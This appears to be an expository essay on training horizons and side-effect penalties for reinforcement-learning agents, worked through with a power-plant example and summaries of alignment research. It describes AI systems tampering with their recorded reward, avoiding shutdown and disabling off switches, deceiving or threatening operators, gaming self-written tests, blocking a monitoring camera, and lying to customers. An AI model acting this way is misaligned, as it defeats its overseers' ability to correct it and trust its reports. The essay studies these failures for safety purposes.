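Suppose the plant's agent can install a program at step 60 that will eventually let it set its own recorded reward. Installing it reduces output by 5 units. The program takes 60 steps to get past the plant's security, and from step 120 it raises the agent's reward by 10 units per step. If the episode ends at step 100, the agent would lose 5 units and gain nothing, so it doesn't install the program. If the plant runs forever and γ is 0.99, the extra reward is worth 10 × 0.99^60 / (1 − 0.99), or 547 units, so the agent installs it. It would do the same at any γ above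 about 0.943.

### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Few agents will get an opportunity like that, but some kinds of influence help with almost any goal. An agent that is still running, for example, can do more than one that somebody has switched off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this idea precise for environments with finitely many states. They measure the power that a state gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

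```
POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest discounted return available from state s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front converts the rest into an average per step. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of ⅔, because the agent can pick the better of two random rewards.

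At γ = 0, having options is worth nothing, since the best policy simply moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. A small example shows how this changes as γ rises. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or move to a second state and from there settle permanently in any of 99 others. With random rewards as before, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is

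```
(1−γ)/2 + 0.99 γ
```

That is 50% at γ = 0, 74.5% at γ = 0.5 and 94% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 99% as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action, so their theorems don't depend on random rewards. Their results for all discount factors require the options after one action to include an exact copy of the options after the other, which they admit is hard to satisfy. Their broader results, including that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, hold at γ = 1, where the agent maximizes long-run average reward. They conjecture that with γ close to 1, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

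The theorems are based on counting reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training rarely finds in complex environments. So they give a reason to expect far-sighted agents to value staying in operation, but no estimate of how often a trained agent would act to keep itself running.

A far-sighted agent can also be careful for the same mathematical reason. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would permanently remove options. At γ = 0, this reason for care disappears, along with the reason to avoid shutdown. But even a far-sighted agent protects only what its own reward depends on, so it would still let the coolant poison a river whose condition did not affect that reward.

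### A room that opens after the last reward

Ending the rewards at step 100 doesn't help if the agent can gain control before then. If the program needed only 20 steps to get past the plant's security, the agent would control its reward from step 80 to step 100 and gain 205 units overall.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) closes this gap with a physical barrier. The paper describes an idealized agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

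BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until that reward is final. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward, however intelligent the agent is.

The agent also has to believe this, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it might not. The computer keeps the rewards in its memory, so the agent might suppose that its reward is the stored number rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something, after leaving the room, that leads to tampering with the memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with it, both beliefs fit everything the agent has observed.

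Cohen and colleagues address this by making the second belief less credible from the start. A model that predicts rewards from outside events has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory during the episode, the agent gives it a prior probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. They prove that the probability that the agent will eventually plan only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. In a harmless model, the agent's actions can't affect its current reward through the outside world.

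The proof assumes that accurate models without this property always need more memory than the true one. The evidence for this assumption is thin. Memory use increased with the size of the environment among successful reinforcement learners on a public leaderboard.

There is also a proof that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whose choices it sometimes follows. But nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. The safety proof covers only its long-run behaviour.

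The agent still has some incentives inside the room. Opening the door early forfeits the remaining rewards, so the agent has a reason to persuade the operator to stay. Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The agent would have no reason to call off the threat once it was made, because damage outside never affects its reward. They think the threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

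An agent can cause damage after an episode ends without threatening anyone. Suppose the operator asks BoMAI for a maintenance plan and rewards the agent if the plan looks good. The agent will produce the most convincing plan it can find. If the plan ruins the cooling lines a year later, that won't change the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent might deceive the operator in this way, but they don't consider it dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail.

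The short horizon helps here because the agent gains nothing by defending its earlier work. But this protects the plant only if somebody asks before carrying out the plan and the operator can recognize a good argument.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A sealed room is no use for an agent that has to run a plant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single action instead, and leave the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

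```
r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)
```

r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI model. Overseers have to predict the results rather than wait to see them, since waiting would bring back the incentives of ordinary training.

At the plant, the shortcut brings an immediate reward of 1. If the overseer expects the shortcut to cause the 500-unit failure, they give it an approval of −500, and the agent flushes the lines instead, even if the failure would come long after the episode. But the agent takes the shortcut if the overseer doesn't know about corrosion and gives it an approval of 0.

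Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a faulty reward with a plan whose steps achieve nothing on their own. Their theorem uses a diagram with an arrow wherever one quantity influences another. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for the action.

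In ordinary training, such paths run through all later states to all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. With MONA, only r_I and r_A for the current action count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two rewards and the state right after its action, but no later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

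#### Writing tests

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for quality, which has a weight of 0.1, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the total reward in ordinary training is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is 0.09 for both, so training doesn't push the agent towards trivial tests.

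Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method on 649 problems and set 500 others aside for evaluation. Under ordinary training, the models learned to write simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give a number for the size of the gap.

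The setup may have exaggerated the difference. The length penalty, which the researchers call small, typically came to between 0.2 and 1 point, while passing every test earned only 1 point. The penalty therefore strongly favored short programs, which probably made trivial tests more attractive. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

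#### Blocking the camera

Another experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each step that pushes a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

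To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy for the intended task and used its state values as approval, sometimes adding random errors. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With perfect approval, one-step agents did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval contained large errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

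Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the original team released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheating, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

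In these PPO runs, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers that predict whether an action belongs to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from this result whether imperfect approval is safe.

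#### Where MONA stops working

If an action is harmful by itself and the overseer approves it, MONA does not prevent it. In the test-writing task, for example, the agent could write a program that simply contains the expected answer to each test. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a severe constraint for very capable agents.

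An agent trained this way also misses good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers doubt that it could have found Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder. They would rather improve monitoring than use MONA for current systems, and propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

The theorem also does not rule out all multi-step cheating. An agent may take the first step of such a plan because it happens to look good in the short term, and then find that the next step brings immediate reward.

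### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

Richard Ngo questioned in 2020 what a short horizon achieves if the overseer's approval already reflects the distant future. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates this objection with an agent that adds features to a company's software. A person rewards each feature immediately, based on a guess at how many users it will attract. The agent learns to make the same forecast and pick the features it expects to attract the most users. The training horizon never extends beyond one feature, but the agent ends up planning for long-term growth.

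The objection also has a mathematical form. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. A designer can convert it into a reward for ordinary, far-sighted training:

```
R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)
```

When the learner adds γ times the best Q-value in the next state to the reward R, the two terms with γ cancel, leaving M(s, a) as the action's Q-value. A far-sighted agent with reward R therefore has the same best actions as a short-sighted agent with approval M.

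Defenders of myopic training accept this, and they agree that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. They argue that it makes mistakes in the reward function less dangerous. Designers usually forget something when they write a reward function, and a far-sighted agent can exploit the omission with a long plan, which often begins with gaining power. If the agent is instead trained on an overseer's approval of each action, the overseer would have to approve every step of that plan. An overseer who sees the agent working its way into the plant's security system will presumably disapprove, even if the designer never thought to mention security in the reward.

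Critics reply that an overseer who judges actions by their expected outcome can repeat one mistake many times. If the agent's reports misrepresent where its plan leads, the overseer will approve every step. Judging early is also difficult. The response to an agent's email, for example, may show whether sending it was a good idea. Ordinary training can wait for the response, but an overseer who has to judge at once can only guess. If the overseer waits too, the agent can again gain from a plan that produces a misleading response.

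Both methods in the test-writing experiment used the same faulty scores, yet only ordinary training, which also rewarded the tests for the program's later success, taught the model to exploit the fault. The short horizon made a mistake in the reward less harmful, as defenders of short horizons expected. But the task had only two steps, so the agent could not mislead an overseer gradually, which is what the critics worry about.

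Approval based on long-term consequences may also encourage the long-term goals that a short horizon is supposed to prevent. Carlsmith thinks that goals beyond the episode become more likely if training uses long episodes, or if it uses short episodes to teach long-term planning. *Non-myopia stories* adds that a goal without a deadline may be simpler to learn. For example, an agent that collects stamps only until 11:59 pm today must learn that deadline, which an agent that collects them for as long as it can doesn't need.

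### The button and the shortcut

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a simple test of short-sightedness. Pressing a button gives the agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode but takes away 10 units in the next. An agent passes the test if it presses the button. An agent that refuses gives up reward now for reward later, much like one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims after deployment.

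The plant's shortcut has the same structure, but here the owner wants the agent to refuse it. An agent that passes the safety test by ignoring everything after the episode will let the plant fail. The owner needs an agent that ignores its own later reward but still cares about later harm to the plant. Shortening the horizon can't teach the agent to treat the two differently, because training expresses both the agent's later gains and the harm to the plant as reward.

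An agent that values only the current episode's reward might still refuse to press the button. It might reason that the agent in the previous episode thinks exactly as it does, so both will press or both will refuse. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refuse, it gets 0. It might also refuse because it is unsure which episode it is in. Suppose pressing the button instead gives every agent after step 1,000 a penalty of 10 units. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step does better by refusing.

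One reader replied that policy-gradient training should discourage agents from assuming that their predecessors reason as they do, if it includes suitable situations, although selection between whole policies might encourage it. The reader was more concerned about agents that are unsure where they are, because training probably does little to shape those beliefs. Neither kind of refusal would help the plant much, because both protect reward, and late damage may never reduce any agent's reward.

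### Takeover and neglect at the plant

Now suppose that the agent can install the program that needs 60 steps, and can also leave a small leak unrepaired. Ignoring the leak saves 1 unit of output at step 60 and causes a loss of 500 units at step 150. Taken separately, the two choices change the agent's return as follows:

| Rewards that count | Installing the program | Ignoring the leak |
|---|---|---|
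| Up to step 100, γ = 1 | −5 | +1 |
| Up to step 200, γ = 1 | +805 | −499 |
| All, γ = 0.99 | +542 | −201 |

With the short horizon, the agent stays out of the security system but ignores the leak. With a longer one, it installs the program and, judging by the table, would repair the leak. But once the agent can set its recorded reward, at step 120, it can also hide the loss at step 150. Ignoring the leak then gains it 1 unit, and the owner suffers both kinds of harm. A longer horizon protects against the leak only if the agent can't take control of the measurement.

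The two dangers also differ in what people can do about them. An agent that wants lasting control has a reason to stop anyone who tries to remove its program. An agent that ignores the leak gains nothing from the damage, so it has no reason to hinder repairs after step 100, though it might hinder them earlier if they would interrupt production. But it would also ignore a leak that caused damage nobody could repair.

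A cutoff is therefore most useful when the main danger is an agent that could benefit from lasting power, and when gaining that power takes longer than the episode. It does not prevent a takeover that increases the agent's reward before the last reward is given, or restrain an agent that has longer-term goals for some other reason. An agent that can only open and close valves has no way to gain lasting control, so a short horizon merely removes its reason to fix the leak.

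## How can damage after the episode be made to count in training?

A designer can make the plant's later failures count by changing what goes into the score, while keeping the agent's episode at 100 steps. Lengthening the episode would only move the agent's careless last steps later. The designer can wait for the damage before computing the score, predict the damage, penalize the agent for the condition in which it leaves the plant, or make the agent restore the plant's condition. In the examples below, the agent takes the shortcut at step 60 for a gain of 1 unit, the failure at step 110 causes a loss of 500 units, and γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

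### Waiting for the outcome

If the designer computes the score at step 110 or later, the shortcut lowers it by 499 units. Someone has to run the plant between the end of the episode and the scoring, preferably by following a fixed routine, so that differences in the score reflect what the agent did.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used a delayed score of this kind to train a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The program recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from hospital records covering up to three days per patient in four-hour steps. The researchers sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of each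 record, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers attached the 90-day outcome to the last step of the record, so the discount factor of 0.99 per step applied only to the steps with treatment. At the first of 20 decisions, the outcome still kept 83% of its weight. If the reward had been placed 90 days away, which is 540 steps of four hours, it would have kept only 0.4%.

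Some critics would have preferred a quicker reward, such as keeping blood pressure above a target. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) replies that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that improving short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. For example, doctors often give extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, but the fluid may harm the organs later.

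On records from 128 other hospitals, the program's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. These records lacked 90-day outcomes, so the test used deaths in hospital instead. Nobody had treated a patient on the program's advice, and the estimates are fragile. The same kind of calculation can favour giving no drugs at all. The team replied that in this case the estimate is based only on the healthiest patients.

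Using old records spares the designer the wait for damage to appear. If training needed 100 rounds of updates, and the policy from each round had to be tried out for 90 days before the next, the waiting alone would take almost 25 years.

Waiting also adds noise, because more unrelated things happen in 90 days than in one. To make a difference of Δ between two equal groups stand out at twice its standard error, each group needs about

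```
n = 8 σ² / Δ²
```

cases, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If about 20% of patients die, a treatment that changes the death rate by one percentage point needs about 12,800 patients in each group. The program learned from a database of about 17,000 admissions, which it had to spread over 750 states.

Suppose unrelated events in the plant change the score by about 2 units per step, independently of each other. The score then has a standard deviation of 20 units after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. The 500-unit failure is easy to detect at both points. But a leak that lowers the score by 5 units would take 128 runs in each group to detect at step 100 and 1,280 at step 1,000.

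Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the sepsis program from its published code and found both kinds of trouble. For one patient recovering well from heart surgery, the program recommended a large dose of fluids and vasopressors. Only six patients in that state had received this treatment. All six survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. If the two treatments were equally good, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. Recommendations like this were common. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it only about six times per state.

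Ji and colleagues also traced a bias to how the outcome was attached. The records stop after 20 steps, when many patients are still in intensive care, and the code then moves the patient straight to a final state, alive or dead at 90 days. The model's input doesn't include the step number, so the model can't link these endings to the cutoff. It spreads them over the whole stay and predicts that patients will leave too early. In 53% of the simulated stays that ended in survival, the patient left while still on vasopressors, compared with 5% of the stays that ended in a real discharge.

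The plant's designer can avoid this bias by giving the learner the step number, or by using a method such as GRPO, which scores whole attempts and doesn't model how one state leads to the next. For a coding agent, the designer could run a copy of the finished system for a week, or send that copy a week's worth of requests in an hour.

A grader cannot wait forever, and one who waits until step 150 would miss a failure at step 10,000. Grading later also gives the agent more time to benefit from a program that controls its recorded reward.

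### Rewarding a forecast

The designer can instead compute the score at step 100 and include a forecast F of what the plant's condition will later cost or earn:

```
score = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_100 + F(s_101)
```

Control engineers call F a terminal value. Like bootstrapping at a time limit, it accounts for consequences after the episode ends. F can come from engineers, old records or another model instead of the learner's own estimate, so it also works with methods that have no value function.

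Even a poor forecast can deter the shortcut. If inspectors notice the corrosion in only one case out of 100 and then subtract the full 500 units, the expected penalty is 5 units, five times the gain. But the forecast, like a value estimate at a time limit, has to differ depending on whether the plant skipped the flush.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) uses a terminal cost in planning for a robot that rearranges blocks. The robot's first task is to put block A in a red region. A planner that considers only this task moves block F into the blue region along the way, and then has to move F again when the next task is to put block B there. A planner that adds the expected cost of later tasks moves F directly to an unused white region, which takes slightly more effort. This planner needs information about what kinds of tasks are likely to come next.

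Forecasts can also improve while the outcome is still unfolding. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) studied how Spotify could learn which new podcasts to recommend. They scored a recommendation by counting the days, out of the next 59, on which the listener returned to the show. The full score is therefore known only after 60 days, but some of the information arrives every day.

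Their model learns from older shows how early listening goes together with later listening. With a single early reading, its forecast reduces to a simple formula, which the plant could use to predict losses from corrosion:

```
forecast = average loss + C / (D + N) · (reading − average reading)
```

D is the variance of the true corrosion between plants, N is the variance of the measurement noise, and C is the covariance between the true corrosion and the later loss. Suppose the average loss is 50 units, the average reading is 2 millimetres, C is 60, and D and N are both 1. A reading of 5 millimetres gives a forecast loss of 140 units. If the designer instead takes ten readings that average 5 millimetres, N falls to 0.1 and the forecast rises to 214 units, because noise is less likely to explain the high result.

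McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations with 200 shows. A version that waited for full scores had no useful data for the first 60 days. Another version, which used only whether listeners came back the day after discovering a show, did about as well as the forecasting version for a month. It then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that were not the best over two months. The forecasting version came closest to an ideal learner that received all 59 days of data at once. Given enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variation in how well shows kept their audience, and the first month explained 95%.

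The method needs a history of similar cases that somebody followed to the end. The podcasts were also fixed, so they could not change to look better on the second day, but a trained agent can change its behaviour to improve its forecast. If the forecast depends on a corrosion gauge at one spot, training will favour keeping that spot clean.

Training on a good enough forecast of an action's later consequences has the same effect as waiting to observe them. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who predicts, right after an action, how many gold coins it will eventually bring, and updates the model before any coins arrive. If the prediction is perfect, the update is identical to one made after the coins are counted.

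### Ratings after a simulated outcome

When people rate a chatbot's advice right after receiving it, their rating depends partly on how they expect the advice to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such ratings or comparisons. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. When a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely said two products had it.

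Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the consequences have been simulated. A simulated customer chats with the assistant and decides whether to buy. Another language model then simulates what the customer finds out afterwards, before the evaluator rates the conversation. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so raising false hopes no longer improves the rating. In the 8K example, the retrained model said none of the products qualified.

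Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. They scored each decision as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
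| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, the first assistant's customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet when they left the chat they were slightly more satisfied than the other assistant's customers. Anyone who computed the reward at that moment would have chosen the worse assistant.

This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the forecast was easy because the outcome mostly depended on whether a product had a feature already listed in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect, and corrosion in a plant is closer to such a chain.

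They also argue that errors in the simulator give the assistant no reason to distort anything, because its words can't change those errors. That protects against persuasion, but not against fixed errors. If the simulator doesn't model corrosion, the shortcut gains 1 unit in every simulation, and training will reinforce it without any deception.

### Confusing a forecast with a reward

A forecast that is harmless when the designer adds it to the reward once can cause serious trouble when it is added at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and an attempt to move on takes it to a preparatory state with a small probability ε. The preparatory state gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a reward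 of M and leads back to the common state.

If the agent always moves on, its average reward per step is

```
ε (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)
```

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, that is 0.97 units. Suppose the designer gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 because reaching it is a good sign. With this reward, going around the loop earns 1.03 units per step, but waiting in the preparatory state earns 5. The agent therefore waits there forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

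Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. Designers can also mix in value without noticing. People who compare short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, but the usual learning method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. If the clips are single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. An agent trained on learned rewards in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

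The result requires a goal that the agent can't reach often and a low-reward state near it where the agent can linger. The plant could have something similar. Suppose running it earns 2 units of reward per step and leaves the lines dirty half the time. Because clean lines prevent failures, the designer adds 5 units for every step with clean lines. The agent then earns an average of 4.5 units per step by running the plant, less than the 5 it would earn by shutting it down with clean lines.

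Designers who want feedback at every step can pay for changes in the forecast instead:

```
r_t + F(s_{t+1}) − F(s_t)
```

Over the episode, the added terms sum to F(s_101) − F(s_1), however often the agent dirties and cleans the lines. This is the final forecast minus a constant, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the plant idle. MONA's overseer can safely give the forecast itself as reward at every action, because the MONA agent never adds up rewards across actions.

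### Penalizing the condition the agent leaves behind

Waiting and forecasting both require someone to put a price on the damage, so neither protects the river that no reward reflects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for disrupting the environment:

```
r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})
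```

Here s′ is a baseline, the state that the designer compares with the actual one, d measures how much worse the actual state is, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, uses the options that the agent has destroyed:

```
d(s; s′) = average over all states x of  max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )
```

R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent can reach x from s quickly and 0 if it can't reach x. Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, replaces the states x with a set of reward functions and compares how well the agent could do on each. It usually counts gains as well as losses, so it can also penalize an agent for acquiring power.

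The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In Box, the agent has to push a box aside and should avoid the shorter route, which traps the box in a corner. A score of 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one:

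| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, compared with the starting state | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Same, compared with doing nothing since the start | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| Same, compared with doing nothing on the last step only | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Difficulty of returning to that last baseline | about 1 | about 1 | 0 |

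An agent penalized for differences from the starting state takes the dish away to stop the person from eating it. An agent penalized for differences from a world where it never acted saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the world with one where the agent did nothing on the last step only. However, the researchers chose β, the weight of the penalty, separately for each grid by checking which value produced the desired behaviour, and this check isn't possible for damage nobody has thought of.

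The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects unless the designer adds something to it. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact at the next step, so there is no penalty. It breaks two steps later, but it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the step before, so there is still no penalty.

The plant's failure can go uncounted in the same way. Suppose a special repair could remove the corrosion at any time before step 110. Just after taking the shortcut, the agent can still bring the plant into any condition, so it has lost no options. The failure removes some of those options only after the episode has ended.

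Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline, and the agent does nothing further in either. A difference k steps ahead gets the weight (1−γ)γ^k. The failure comes 49 steps after step 61, so at γ = 0.99 the shortcut gets 61% of the penalty it would get if the plant failed at once. The rollouts can continue past step 100, where the episode ends. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared the two futures at just one later moment, which is simpler but can miss the failure. For example, a comparison 40 steps after step 61 would fall at step 101, nine steps before the failure.

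"Doing nothing" is a bad baseline for this plant, though, because the shortcut is to skip flushing the lines. If the baseline also skips the flush, both futures contain the failure and the penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The plant's designer has to use routine operation, including the flushes, as the baseline, and so has to know beforehand that a safe routine includes flushing.

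Rollouts can also penalize the wrong action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door brings no benefit. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent's behavior with doing nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

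But the agent put the vase back on the belt under that same baseline. In both cases, the agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action. People want it to close the door but not to break the vase, and the comparison with inaction doesn't distinguish the two. In the plant, this baseline would give an agent that had skipped a flush a reason to repair the lines at step 70, but perhaps also a reason to undo useful work.

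The 2020 paper also argues that lost options matter because someone may want to use the same environment for another task. At the end of the episode, the agent gets a reward of β times the average of γ^N over possible next tasks, where N is the number of steps the best policy would need for each. Suppose a next task takes 20 steps in a sound plant and 25 in a corroded one that needs repair first. At γ = 0.99, the corrosion lowers γ^N for that task from 0.82 to 0.78. If the plant can't be repaired and the task is impossible, γ^N falls to 0.

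This calculation assumes that whoever comes next acts perfectly, and therefore knows about the corrosion and repairs it in time, but the owner may not know about it. Inaction rollouts instead assume that nobody will react.

Rewarding future tasks also gives the agent a reason to take the food away from the hungry person, since the agent might need it for a future task. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues give credit for a future task only to the extent that an agent that had followed the baseline could also complete it. They prove that this removes the incentive in environments without randomness, and it worked in their grid worlds.

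Keeping options open can conflict with keeping the agent under control. In another of the 2018 experiments, the penalty compared the agent's results with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start. Agents learned to disable their off switch when this penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. All these measures also have to cover many states or tasks. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact version of relative reachability intractable beyond grid worlds, and suggest using a representative sample of states.

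### Making the agent undo its work

An agent that restores everything before the episode ends can't cause damage afterward. *Leave No Trace* (2017), by Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine, trains an agent both to do a task and to return to states like those it started from. Returning has its own value function, which estimates how well the agent could get back from any state. The agent doesn't take actions that would make this value too low.

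Whether this protects the plant depends on whether the agent must undo the damage or only be able to undo it. If the lines can be repaired until step 109, the shortcut passes the test at step 60 because the agent could still return to a clean plant. The agent then finishes its work without making the repair, and the failure comes at step 110. If the agent must hand over clean lines at step 100 and the repair loses it 3 units, the shortcut leaves it 2 units worse off overall, so it flushes the lines instead of taking the shortcut.

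The threshold matters too. Suppose the repair succeeds 95% of the time and the designer allows any action that the agent has at least a 90% chance of reversing. The agent may then take the shortcut, and even if it always attempts the repair, the owner loses 25 units on average because some repairs fail.

Many tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes forbids the omelette, and a penalty for irreversibility is the same whether the agent breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. In the last row of the grid-world results, pushing the box aside was irreversible in either direction, so both routes got the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one and trapped the box. Relative reachability avoided this because it gives a larger penalty for pushing the box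 into a corner, which rules out more states.

A language-model agent can undo many changes to files if a copy was saved, but it can't take back an email it has sent. The designer also has to exempt the change the user asked for. If the training system wipes the machine after each task, as T1's does, the agent gets no practice in cleaning up unless the grader checks the machine before the wipe.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

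The table compares the methods on the shortcut at step 60. The assumed values are a forecast failure probability of 80%, a side-effect penalty weight β of 100, and a 40% loss of reachable states if the plant fails.

| Method | Change in the agent's score | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Grading at step 150 | −499 | How long the damage takes to appear, and how to measure its cost |
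| Forecast at step 100 | −399 | Which signs precede a failure, and what a failure costs |
| Side-effect penalty with rollouts | −23 | How the plant develops under routine operation, and which routine is safe |
| Clean lines required at step 100 | −2 | What the agent has to restore, and how to check it |

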